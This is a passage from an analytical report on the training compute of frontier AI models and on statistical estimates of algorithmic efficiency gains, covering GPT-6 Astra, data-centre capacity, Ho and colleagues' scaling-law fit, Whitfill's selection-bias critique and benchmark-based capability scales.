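| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
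| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for the two Chinese companies come from stock-market filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model, and matched those costs to spending one quarter earlier. The MiniMax share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, which suggests that companies behind the frontier may not need fewer experiments even though they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

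These shares allow a rough estimate of how much compute OpenAI could put into final runs. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If half went to research and development and 9.6% of that to final runs, as in 2024, final runs cost about $780 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that buys 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP for all the models OpenAI released from that year's work. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, which would buy 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP on the same assumptions. The shares may change, and newer chips do more computation per dollar, so the second figure could easily be too low.

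### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI has no direct estimate of GPT-5's training compute, and its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) bases that conclusion on what OpenAI had reason to do.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using these methods could cut pre-training compute tenfold and still reach the same performance, for example by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training instead of $200 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with a much smaller training run.

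OpenAI could have made a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it didn't have time. Post-training at that scale would have needed more experiments, more compute for each and more high-quality training tasks, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and regarded that as a disaster.

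The argument is persuasive about the direction, but no usable estimate follows from it. Taken literally, the illustrative $22 million would buy about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. That is less than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, and Epoch AI doesn't claim that GPT-5 was trained with so little compute.

The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is doubtful. Imputation from benchmarks gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the illustrative $200 million would buy 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI elsewhere expects the model to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, or somewhat under $500 million, which would buy up to 3.6 × 10^26. The benchmark figure is probably too low, because GPT-4.5 scored poorly for its size and imputation can't distinguish a small training run from a large one with disappointing results. This bias is the opposite of the usual one and makes GPT-4.5 look more efficient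 than it was.

Epoch AI also forecast that the next flagship, "GPT-6", would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, mainly because developers would run out of post-training gains that needed little extra compute. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute matches it after eight months, and any further increase adds heavily to the total. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI said a shortage of good data or of reinforcement-learning tasks might prevent the increase.

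### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its statements so far support the forecast. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company said it trained Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The article misreads a post by Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as meaning 100,000 server racks. Racks of that type hold 72 GPUs each, so this would require about 7 million GPUs, far more than the site has.

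OpenAI has not disclosed a FLOP figure, the duration or the utilisation. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, without naming a source for the duration. The cost is no independent check, since it is simply 100,000 GPUs times those days at $2.50–3.50 an hour. With the GB200's 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the hardware method gives:

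| Utilisation | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 16-bit peak (Microsoft AI's rate on the same chip) | 3.9 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| 30% of the 16-bit peak | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 30% of the 8-bit peak | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Almost every entry exceeds the higher, cost-based guesses for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's forecast was very probably right. If training used a lot of reinforcement learning, which has low utilisation, the true figure would be closer to the top rows. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't give the split between them.

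The chip count is consistent with satellite images and permits for the site. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from December 2025 until its capacity doubled in May 2026. That is equivalent to 100,000 GB200s, so a run on that many chips in the first months of 2026 would have used the whole site.

### Has any run passed 10^27 FLOP?

OpenAI had probably not done a training run of 10^27 FLOP by late 2025. Training compute had historically grown about a hundredfold with each GPT generation, which would have put GPT-5 well over that figure. But Josh You told Transformer that a 10^27 run would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, out of the roughly 500,000 he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. He said that using around half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible" when the company needed them for users and experiments. He expected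 no pre-training run of that size until 2027.

His minimum leaves little margin. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s produce only 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and would need nearly five months to reach 10^27 FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic, they could reach it in under three months. According to Transformer, xAI was the only company that some people thought had already completed such a run, a claim Transformer calls dubious. The estimates for Grok 4 are at most about half of 10^27 FLOP.

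Hardware is no longer the obstacle it was. By September 2026, Epoch AI described the largest known data centre, the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, as equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. A common assumption for hypothetical runs, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* also uses, is 100 days at 30% utilisation. In 16-bit arithmetic that gives

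700,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 100 × 86,400 × 0.3 ≈ 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

On the same assumption, a 10^27 FLOP training run takes about 390,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's data show five sites above that level by the end of May 2026: New Carlisle, Meta's Prometheus, xAI's Colossus 2, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin and Abilene. A more generous calculation puts the date earlier. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could already do about 70 GPT-4-scale runs in 90 to 100 days. That is about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, but it implies using nearly half of the site's 16-bit peak throughout.

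A developer's computing capacity shows only how large a training run it could have done. The only specific estimate for a finished model is an independent analyst's figure of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The analyst inferred this from Anthropic's likely hardware, and Anthropic has not confirmed it. The estimate assumes that Anthropic used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months of pre-training, at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. The number of chips is plausible, since it is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's total at the end of 2025. Changing any one of the other inputs could bring the estimate below 10^27 FLOP. It would be 6 × 10^26 with 16-bit arithmetic, and slightly under 10^27 at 30% of the 8-bit peak.

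The range for Astra has 10^27 near its middle, and OpenAI passed that level only if the run used 8-bit arithmetic, lasted longer than Infobae reports, or made unusually good use of the chips. At least one developer had quite plausibly passed 10^27 by the autumn of 2026, but no disclosure establishes this, and Epoch AI's September summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run.

### The largest models and the growth trend

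The table lists prominent large models since GPT-4. The grades come from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch labels its Grok 3 figure "high precision" in that list and "Confident" in its main database. A dash marks a model that is not on the list.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Method | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and duration | Low precision |
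| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmarks and hardware | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Operation count from disclosed details | High precision |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware and company statements | High precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10^25 | Stated cost | Low precision |
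| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25, probably too low | Benchmarks | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Guess from earlier Claude models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Company statements | – |
| GPT-5 (2025) | no figure, probably below GPT-4.5 | Argument from incentives | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 4 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^27 | Disclosed chip count, unsourced duration | – |
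| Mythos 5 (2026) | 1.3 × 10^27 | One analyst's inference | – |

Only Llama 3.1 405B has a figure that its developer published. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's full list, nine have high-precision estimates, 14 have low-precision estimates and ten have entries marked speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no number.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The early part of this trend is fairly secure, because developers still published the size of their models and datasets. Entries graded speculative have a limited effect on the recent part, because most of them have no compute figure. A greater weakness is that the recent part depends on one company, xAI. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, compute grew 22-fold on Epoch AI's figures, or almost exactly 5x a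 year. With the plain hardware calculation for Grok 3, 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, the rate is 4.1x. Without xAI, the largest run in the table by then is GPT-4.5, and the rate drops to 1.8x on its benchmark figure or 2.6x if it used 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The trend describes the largest models, which aren't always the best. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. Much of the improvement in the best models over that period must therefore have come from something other than larger final training runs.

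By 2026, even the largest runs seem to have fallen behind the earlier trend of 5x growth a year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4 would have produced a run of about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, which is 3.5 times the top of the range for Astra and 14 times the bottom. Over 100 days at 30% of the 16-bit peak, that run would have needed 2.2 million H100-equivalents, three times the capacity of the largest site and more than OpenAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. The range for Astra corresponds to growth of 2.3x to 3.5x a year since GPT-4. This comparison is only approximate, because a trend fitted to all frontier models since 2020 need not pass through GPT-4, but a moderate adjustment wouldn't close the gap. Epoch AI extended the earlier trends to project around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and the gap casts doubt on that projection too.

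Larger data centres alone cannot sustain 5x annual growth in training compute. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4x a year according to Epoch AI. Together these would give 4.6x. But chips and methods keep improving, so beyond a certain run length a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI puts that limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. After that, a developer who wants to keep up 5x a year would have to spread runs across several sites, build faster, or get more useful operations out of each chip.

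## Statistical models of past progress

If growth in raw compute slows, growth in effective compute will depend more on gains in algorithmic efficiency. No developer publishes an ongoing record of these gains, so researchers estimate them by comparing models from different years.

### A fixed level of performance

The 44-fold gain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* is the reduction in training compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right object for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained public versions of later networks and measured the compute each used to reach that level, calculated as operations per image times the number of images processed. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, two versions of ShuffleNet needed 21 and 25 times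 less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less. A 44-fold gain over seven years is about 1.7x a year.

The estimated efficiency gain depends on some details of training. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x. A smoother learning-rate schedule often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. Progress also differed between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, or 3.9x a year.

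This kind of measure leaves out the gain from reaching a level of performance for the first time. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so there was no older compute figure to compare it with. Hernandez and Brown therefore thought the 44x figure might be a large underestimate of progress in image recognition.

Retraining every model takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* instead fitted a formula based on scaling laws to data on about a hundred image models. It found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it 2.5x a year.

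### A scaling law that changes with time

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and ran their own tests on 25 of them. About 231 had all the data they needed: publication date, number of parameters, training set size, and perplexity on one of three standard texts (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The main analysis used at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 more, so that a few papers with many similar models wouldn't dominate the results.

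Written out, their scaling law with effective parameters and effective data is

L = E + A/(N·e^(mt))^a + B/(D·e^(nt))^b

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and m and n are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. The fit shows how fast each term shrinks with size, which gives a and b, and how fast it shrinks with time, which gives the products am and bn. Dividing these products by a and b gives m and n. Effective compute then grows at the rate m + n and doubles in

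T = ln 2/(m + n)

The first version of the paper estimated a = 0.068, am = 0.004, b = 0.040 and bn = 0.036, which gives m = 0.06 and n = 0.90. Effective compute then grows by a factor of e^0.96, or 2.6, each year and doubles every 8.7 months, close to the paper's own median of 8.4 months.

The sum of m and n is more reliable than either alone. Neither time coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero, but when one came out too high, the other tended to come out too low. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total stayed much more stable.

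Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the formula by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The variant they chose has separate constants for each test text but common exponents and a common rate of progress. It omits the floor E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data, and it explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. Variants in which the exponents changed over time predicted almost as well, so it is unclear from these data whether better methods only shift the scaling curve or also make it steeper.

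The estimate covers pre-training only and doesn't separate better algorithms from better data. It may also include some changes in how researchers ran the tests. Newer models read longer stretches of text at once, which makes the next word easier to predict. The resulting yearly drop in loss was 10–60% as large as the drop from all algorithmic progress, according to a rough calculation in the paper.

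A simpler check in the published version gave slower progress. Ho and colleagues identified models that matched two earlier ones, and found that the compute needed had halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi. These are gains of 2.0x and 1.7x a year, but each estimate comes from only a handful of models.

### The confidence interval and the 22,000x total

The paper's result is usually summarized as a doubling every eight months, or 2.83x a year. Its abstract originally gave a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8x to 5.3x a year. The abstract of the published version, by Ho and colleagues, gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5x to 64x a year. The table compares the estimates in the two versions.

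| Estimate | Doubling time, months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 2.7x (1.8x–6.4x) |
| First version, ten best formulas pooled | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 2.9x (1.6x–256x) |
| Published version, preferred formula | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) | 3.9x (2.1x–12x) |
| Published version, all formulas pooled | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) | 3.0x (1.4x–130x) |

The first two rows give 95% intervals and the third gives a 90% interval. The published paper describes the third interval as 95% in the text and 90% elsewhere.

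The table suggests that the interval widened mostly because the first abstract gave the interval for the preferred formula, while the published abstract gives the one for the pooled formulas. The pooled interval in the first version was already almost as wide as the published one. Ho instead attributes the change to updated data. The pooled interval is the better guide to the uncertainty because nobody knows which formula is right, although Ho and colleagues are sceptical of its fastest rates. According to Epoch AI, MIT researcher Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the paper's code, which changed the numbers very little.

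The paper's best-known number is a total efficiency gain of 22,000x. Both versions of the paper state the total for 2014 to 2023, because 2014 is the date of the earliest model in the dataset with known training compute. Over those nine years, doubling every 7.5 months, the published pooled estimate, gives almost exactly 22,000x, whereas doubling every eight months, or 2.83x a year, gives about 11,600x. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000x as the gain from 2012 to 2023, the period the dataset covers, but 2.83x a year over those eleven years would give about 93,000x. Spreading the 22,000x over eleven years gives 2.5x a year, which understates the paper's estimated rate.

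The total is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain of 22,000x, or even 10,000x. They found no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one. If the gain varies with the scale of training, the total could be wrong even when the yearly rate is right for typical models.

### Dividing progress between compute and methods

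Ho and colleagues also ask how much of the improvement came from larger training runs. One way to measure this is to count doublings of effective compute. They estimate that physical compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023. Combined with a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, this increased effective compute about 22-billion-fold, with physical compute supplying 58% of the doublings. The million-fold figure is rounded. If compute doubled every six months, the trend they cite, it would grow 260,000-fold in nine years, and its share would be 56%.

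The other way uses Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. Suppose perplexity fell from 100 to 40 between two models, and that the extra compute alone would have cut it to 50 and the better methods alone to 80. Compute lowers perplexity by 50 points if it is added first and by 40 if it is added second, an average of 45. Methods lower it by 20 or 10, an average of 15. Compute therefore gets 75% of the credit and methods get 25%.

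In the published version of their paper, Ho and colleagues use this technique to attribute 44% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to better algorithms. Both are older designs that read text one token at a time. The share falls to 18% between the LSTM and an early transformer from 2018, and to 7% between that transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3. Overall, they attribute 60–95% of the gains to scaling and 5–40% to better algorithms.

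The falling share more likely reflects faster growth in compute than slower improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found that methods improved slightly faster after each date, with a pronounced difference only for 2017. If developers had kept compute constant, the same improvements in methods would have accounted for all of the progress.

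Some of the progress attributed to compute may also be due to better methods. By the paper's estimate, switching from earlier architectures to the transformer was equivalent to using 9.6 times as much compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or roughly two years of progress. But if the transformer also made it worthwhile to train much larger models, the analysis attributes that benefit to compute.

### Selection bias

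The formula assigns the same quality of methods to every model from the same date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some developers have better methods than others in the same year, and that a developer's methods influence how much compute it uses. If methods and compute are correlated within a year, the fit gives a wrong estimate of the effect of compute, and therefore of the remaining progress, which is attributed to software.

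An invented example shows the direction of the error. Two developers each train one model a year for two years, and one score point corresponds to one doubling of effective compute. Between the first year and the second, both developers double their compute and make their methods four times as efficient, so the true rate of software progress is 4x a year. In the first score column, the larger developer's methods are twice as efficient as the smaller one's, and in the second they are half as efficient.

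| Model | Compute | Score if the larger developer has better methods | Score if the smaller developer has better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, smaller developer | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Year 1, larger developer | 4 | 13 | 12 |
| Year 2, smaller developer | 2 | 13 | 14 |
| Year 2, larger developer | 8 | 16 | 15 |

Suppose an analyst sees only the compute, the years and one column of scores. In the first score column, a developer with four times the compute of another scores three points higher in the same year, so each doubling of compute appears to add 1.5 points. From year 1 to year 2, each developer's compute doubles and its score rises by three points. The analyst attributes 1.5 of those points to the extra compute and the other 1.5 to better methods. Better methods therefore appear to add as much as one doubling of compute, which puts software progress at 2x a year, half the true factor.

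In the second score column, four times the compute goes with only one extra point, or half a point per doubling. Compute then accounts for half a point of the three-point rise. The analyst attributes the remaining 2.5 points to five doublings from software, and concludes that software progress is 32x a year. The formula fits all four models perfectly in both cases, so the analyst cannot detect the error from the data.

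Whitfill proves the general result for a simplified version of the formula with only the data term. Under mild assumptions, the estimate is too low if developers with better methods use more data, and too high if they use less. He finds both cases plausible, since a company with strong engineering may have both the best methods and the largest datasets, but a company whose methods already give it the best model has less reason to pay for a bigger run.

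To see how large the error could be, Whitfill simulated results for the dataset sizes and dates in the original study, assuming that data efficiency truly grew 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 16.5% when the correlation between methods and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact values depend on how much he assumed methods vary between developers. The original study's estimate was 90%, close to the 93% in the simulation, so a moderate negative correlation could have made that estimate about twice the true rate.

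He also tentatively estimates the actual error. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the methods the same give an exponent b of about 0.37, whereas the fit to published models gave 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a time coefficient divided by b. If 0.37 is right and the time coefficient is unchanged, the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold.

The factor of nine divides the exponential growth rate, so 2.83x a year would become 1.12x, and a total of 22,000x over nine years would become about 3x. Gundlach and colleagues write that the correction may reduce estimated progress by about an order of magnitude, which readers could easily take to mean that the total falls to 2,200x.

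Selection bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the exponents. In Whitfill's simplified model, the bias that lowers b also raises the time coefficient, by the same amount multiplied by the yearly growth rate of datasets. If bias caused the whole 0.33 drop in b, from 0.37 to 0.04, and datasets grew by only 12% a year, it would have added about 0.037 to the time coefficient. The measured coefficient was 0.036, so there would have been no software progress. Datasets grew much faster than that, which would imply that methods were getting worse.

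Most of the gap therefore needs another explanation. Ho and colleagues point to the sizes of the models in their data. About 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, a range where scaling laws with very different exponents have similar slopes. Another possible explanation is that the formula for the experiments includes the floor E and the preferred fit does not. They give this less weight because adding a floor barely changed their exponents.

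A ninefold error is improbable, but even a small bias could considerably change the central estimate of about 3x a year. If datasets doubled every year and the true exponent was 0.06 instead of 0.04, the same correction would cut the gain in data efficiency from 2.5x to 1.4x a year.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He still thinks software progress is several-fold a year, because several estimation methods give rapid rates and statements from AI companies agree. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He says this estimate could change from one day to the next.

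The agreement between methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them also compare models from developers who chose their own compute. Whitfill argues that this problem affects almost all such studies. He recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or data from cases where a developer's compute changed for reasons unrelated to its methods.

### Software progress when compute growth slows

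*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the value of compute in a way that partly avoids this bias. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

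Their model has two parts. The time horizon H depends on effective compute, the product of software efficiency S and training compute C. Software efficiency improves through experiments, which use compute X:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−β) · X^λ

The growth rate of software efficiency (S) is proportional to X^λ/S^β, where X is experimental compute. If β is above zero, the same amount of experimental compute produces slower growth as software efficiency rises. Growth can stay steady only if X^λ rises as fast as S^β, so in the long run software efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

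Both the time horizon H and total research compute grew at steady rates over the period. In this model, that means H is proportional to (S·C)^γ for some constant γ. If experimental and training compute also grow at the same rate, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would eventually lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14, because training runs and software efficiency would both grow more slowly.

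To estimate γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods for all the models in its family, so differences between developers could not distort the result. They found γ to be about 0.45, which means ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. After they adjusted for models that were not compute-optimal, a single slope for both families explained 95% of the variation, though there was some levelling off at the largest sizes. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured those for Llama less carefully than METR usually does.

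Software progress is then the growth in effective compute that remains after dividing out the growth in training compute. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, which at γ = 0.454 requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If training compute grew 4x a year, software progress accounts for the remaining factor of 3.4. Whitfill and colleagues do this calculation using the non-Chinese models that have both a time horizon and a compute estimate, and get software progress of 3.5x a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9x to 37x.

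In the invented example, an analyst who knew from such an experiment that a doubling is worth one point would get the true answer, 4x, from either column. This estimate is therefore less vulnerable to selection bias than the earlier one. But it is sensitive to the other inputs. If compute grew 5x a year, the remainder in the calculation above would be 2.7x. A slope from two open model families may not apply to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and the compute estimates come from a database by Epoch AI, which inferred some of its figures from benchmark scores. The central figure is close to Ho and colleagues' 3x, but the intervals are so wide that the match is weak evidence for either estimate.

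Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if past growth continued. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate by seven years. The delay is larger for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

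The dates come from extending a trend that ends in 2025, so they would be earlier if the trend has been faster since then. If extra compute is less valuable at larger scales, as the levelling off may indicate, the delays get longer. In a version of the model that allows for this, AI models reach week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

Most of the forecast depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to software progress. Adding human researchers as a second input changes the forecast little. By a rough calculation, halving compute growth would then cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research themselves could change the forecast much more. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which such systems keep improving their own methods without more compute, and Whitfill and colleagues say the model would stop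 being accurate if one began.

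## Comparing models that reach the same score

Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, like the earlier fits, depends on a formula that links compute, time and capability. The fixed-score method, which Hernandez and Brown applied to AlexNet, assumes much less. The analyst finds the first model that reached a given level of capability, and then keeps each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. On a graph with time on the horizontal axis and compute on a logarithmic vertical axis, these record-setting models fall roughly along a line, and its slope gives the yearly fall in compute. For two models that used F₁ and F₂ FLOP and came out t years apart, the efficiency gain per year is

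g = (F₁/F₂)^(1/t)

If the compute needed to reach the same score fell from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in two years, efficiency improved by a factor of the square root of 10, or 3.2x, a year. Hernandez and Brown could retrain the networks themselves, but analysts of large language models have to rely on published scores and, for most models, on outside estimates of compute.

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Another approach is to compare the scores of models trained with the same amount of compute. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, both used the same amount of training compute, but the newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU.

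The estimates support the claim that GPT-3 and *gpt-oss-20b* took similar amounts of compute to train. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A third-party summary puts the training of *gpt-oss-20b* at about 210,000 H100-hours, which is 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% of the H100's 16-bit peak.

Epoch AI converts the difference in scores into an efficiency gain using the trend in MMLU scores as pre-training compute increases among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. It uses this trend to calculate how much compute an older-style model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, then divides that by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually used. The result is a total gain of between 40x and 4,000x over the five years between the models, or 2–5x a year.

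The estimate has errors in both directions. The later GPT models on the reference curve had better methods as well as more compute, so some of the improvement along the curve comes from software, which makes the gain look too small. But gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, after what OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes as a "high-compute" stage of reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had no such training, so the comparison mixes pre-training with post-training, which makes the gain look too large.

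GPT-3 was also trained on too little data for its size, with fewer than two tokens per parameter where about 20 would have been best. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting that mistake. The newer model is far above the usual ratio. It has 3.6 billion active parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, so 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP implies about 14 trillion training tokens, or nearly 4,000 per active parameter. As a result, the model takes little compute to run, but this is probably not the best use of its training compute.

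### One scale for many benchmarks

A single test such as MMLU covers only a few years of progress. Weak models score close to chance on hard tests and strong models get nearly everything right on easy ones, so neither kind of test can separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. It predicts a model's score as

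score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. If one model was scored on benchmarks A and B, and another on B and C, these overlaps let the fit place all three benchmarks on the same scale. The data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, with at least four scores per model.

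A shifted or stretched scale would fit the data equally well, so the paper sets the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any relationship later found between them and capability comes from the scores.

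Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. By September 2026, the highest score was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

A single score leaves out some differences between models. Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models do the opposite. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average.

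### What ten times the compute is worth

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, the paper compares models of different sizes within the same family, as Whitfill and colleagues did. It uses three of Meta's model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k is 0.168.

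Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. In the paper, GPT-5 is 0.68 to 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same gap is 20 points on the ECI. One unit therefore equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points. A tenfold increase in compute adds about ten ECI points, and a doubling adds about three. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so ten times the compute raises the score about as much as eight months of progress at the frontier.

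The ten-point figure is uncertain because k varies between the families, from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2. Across that range, a tenfold increase in compute adds 7 to 13 points. All of these models are also much smaller than today's largest, and the same increase may add fewer points at larger scales.

Time horizons give a rough check on k. The paper finds that a model's time horizon is proportional to e^(3.69C), so ten times the compute should multiply it by 4.2. Whitfill and colleagues found a factor of only 2.8. The paper's formula also gives 2.8 with the lower k from Llama 3.1, one of the two model families they used. This agreement is a reason to take the lower k seriously, although the paper expresses more doubt about it than about the other two values.

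### Estimates of 6x, 10x and 20x a year

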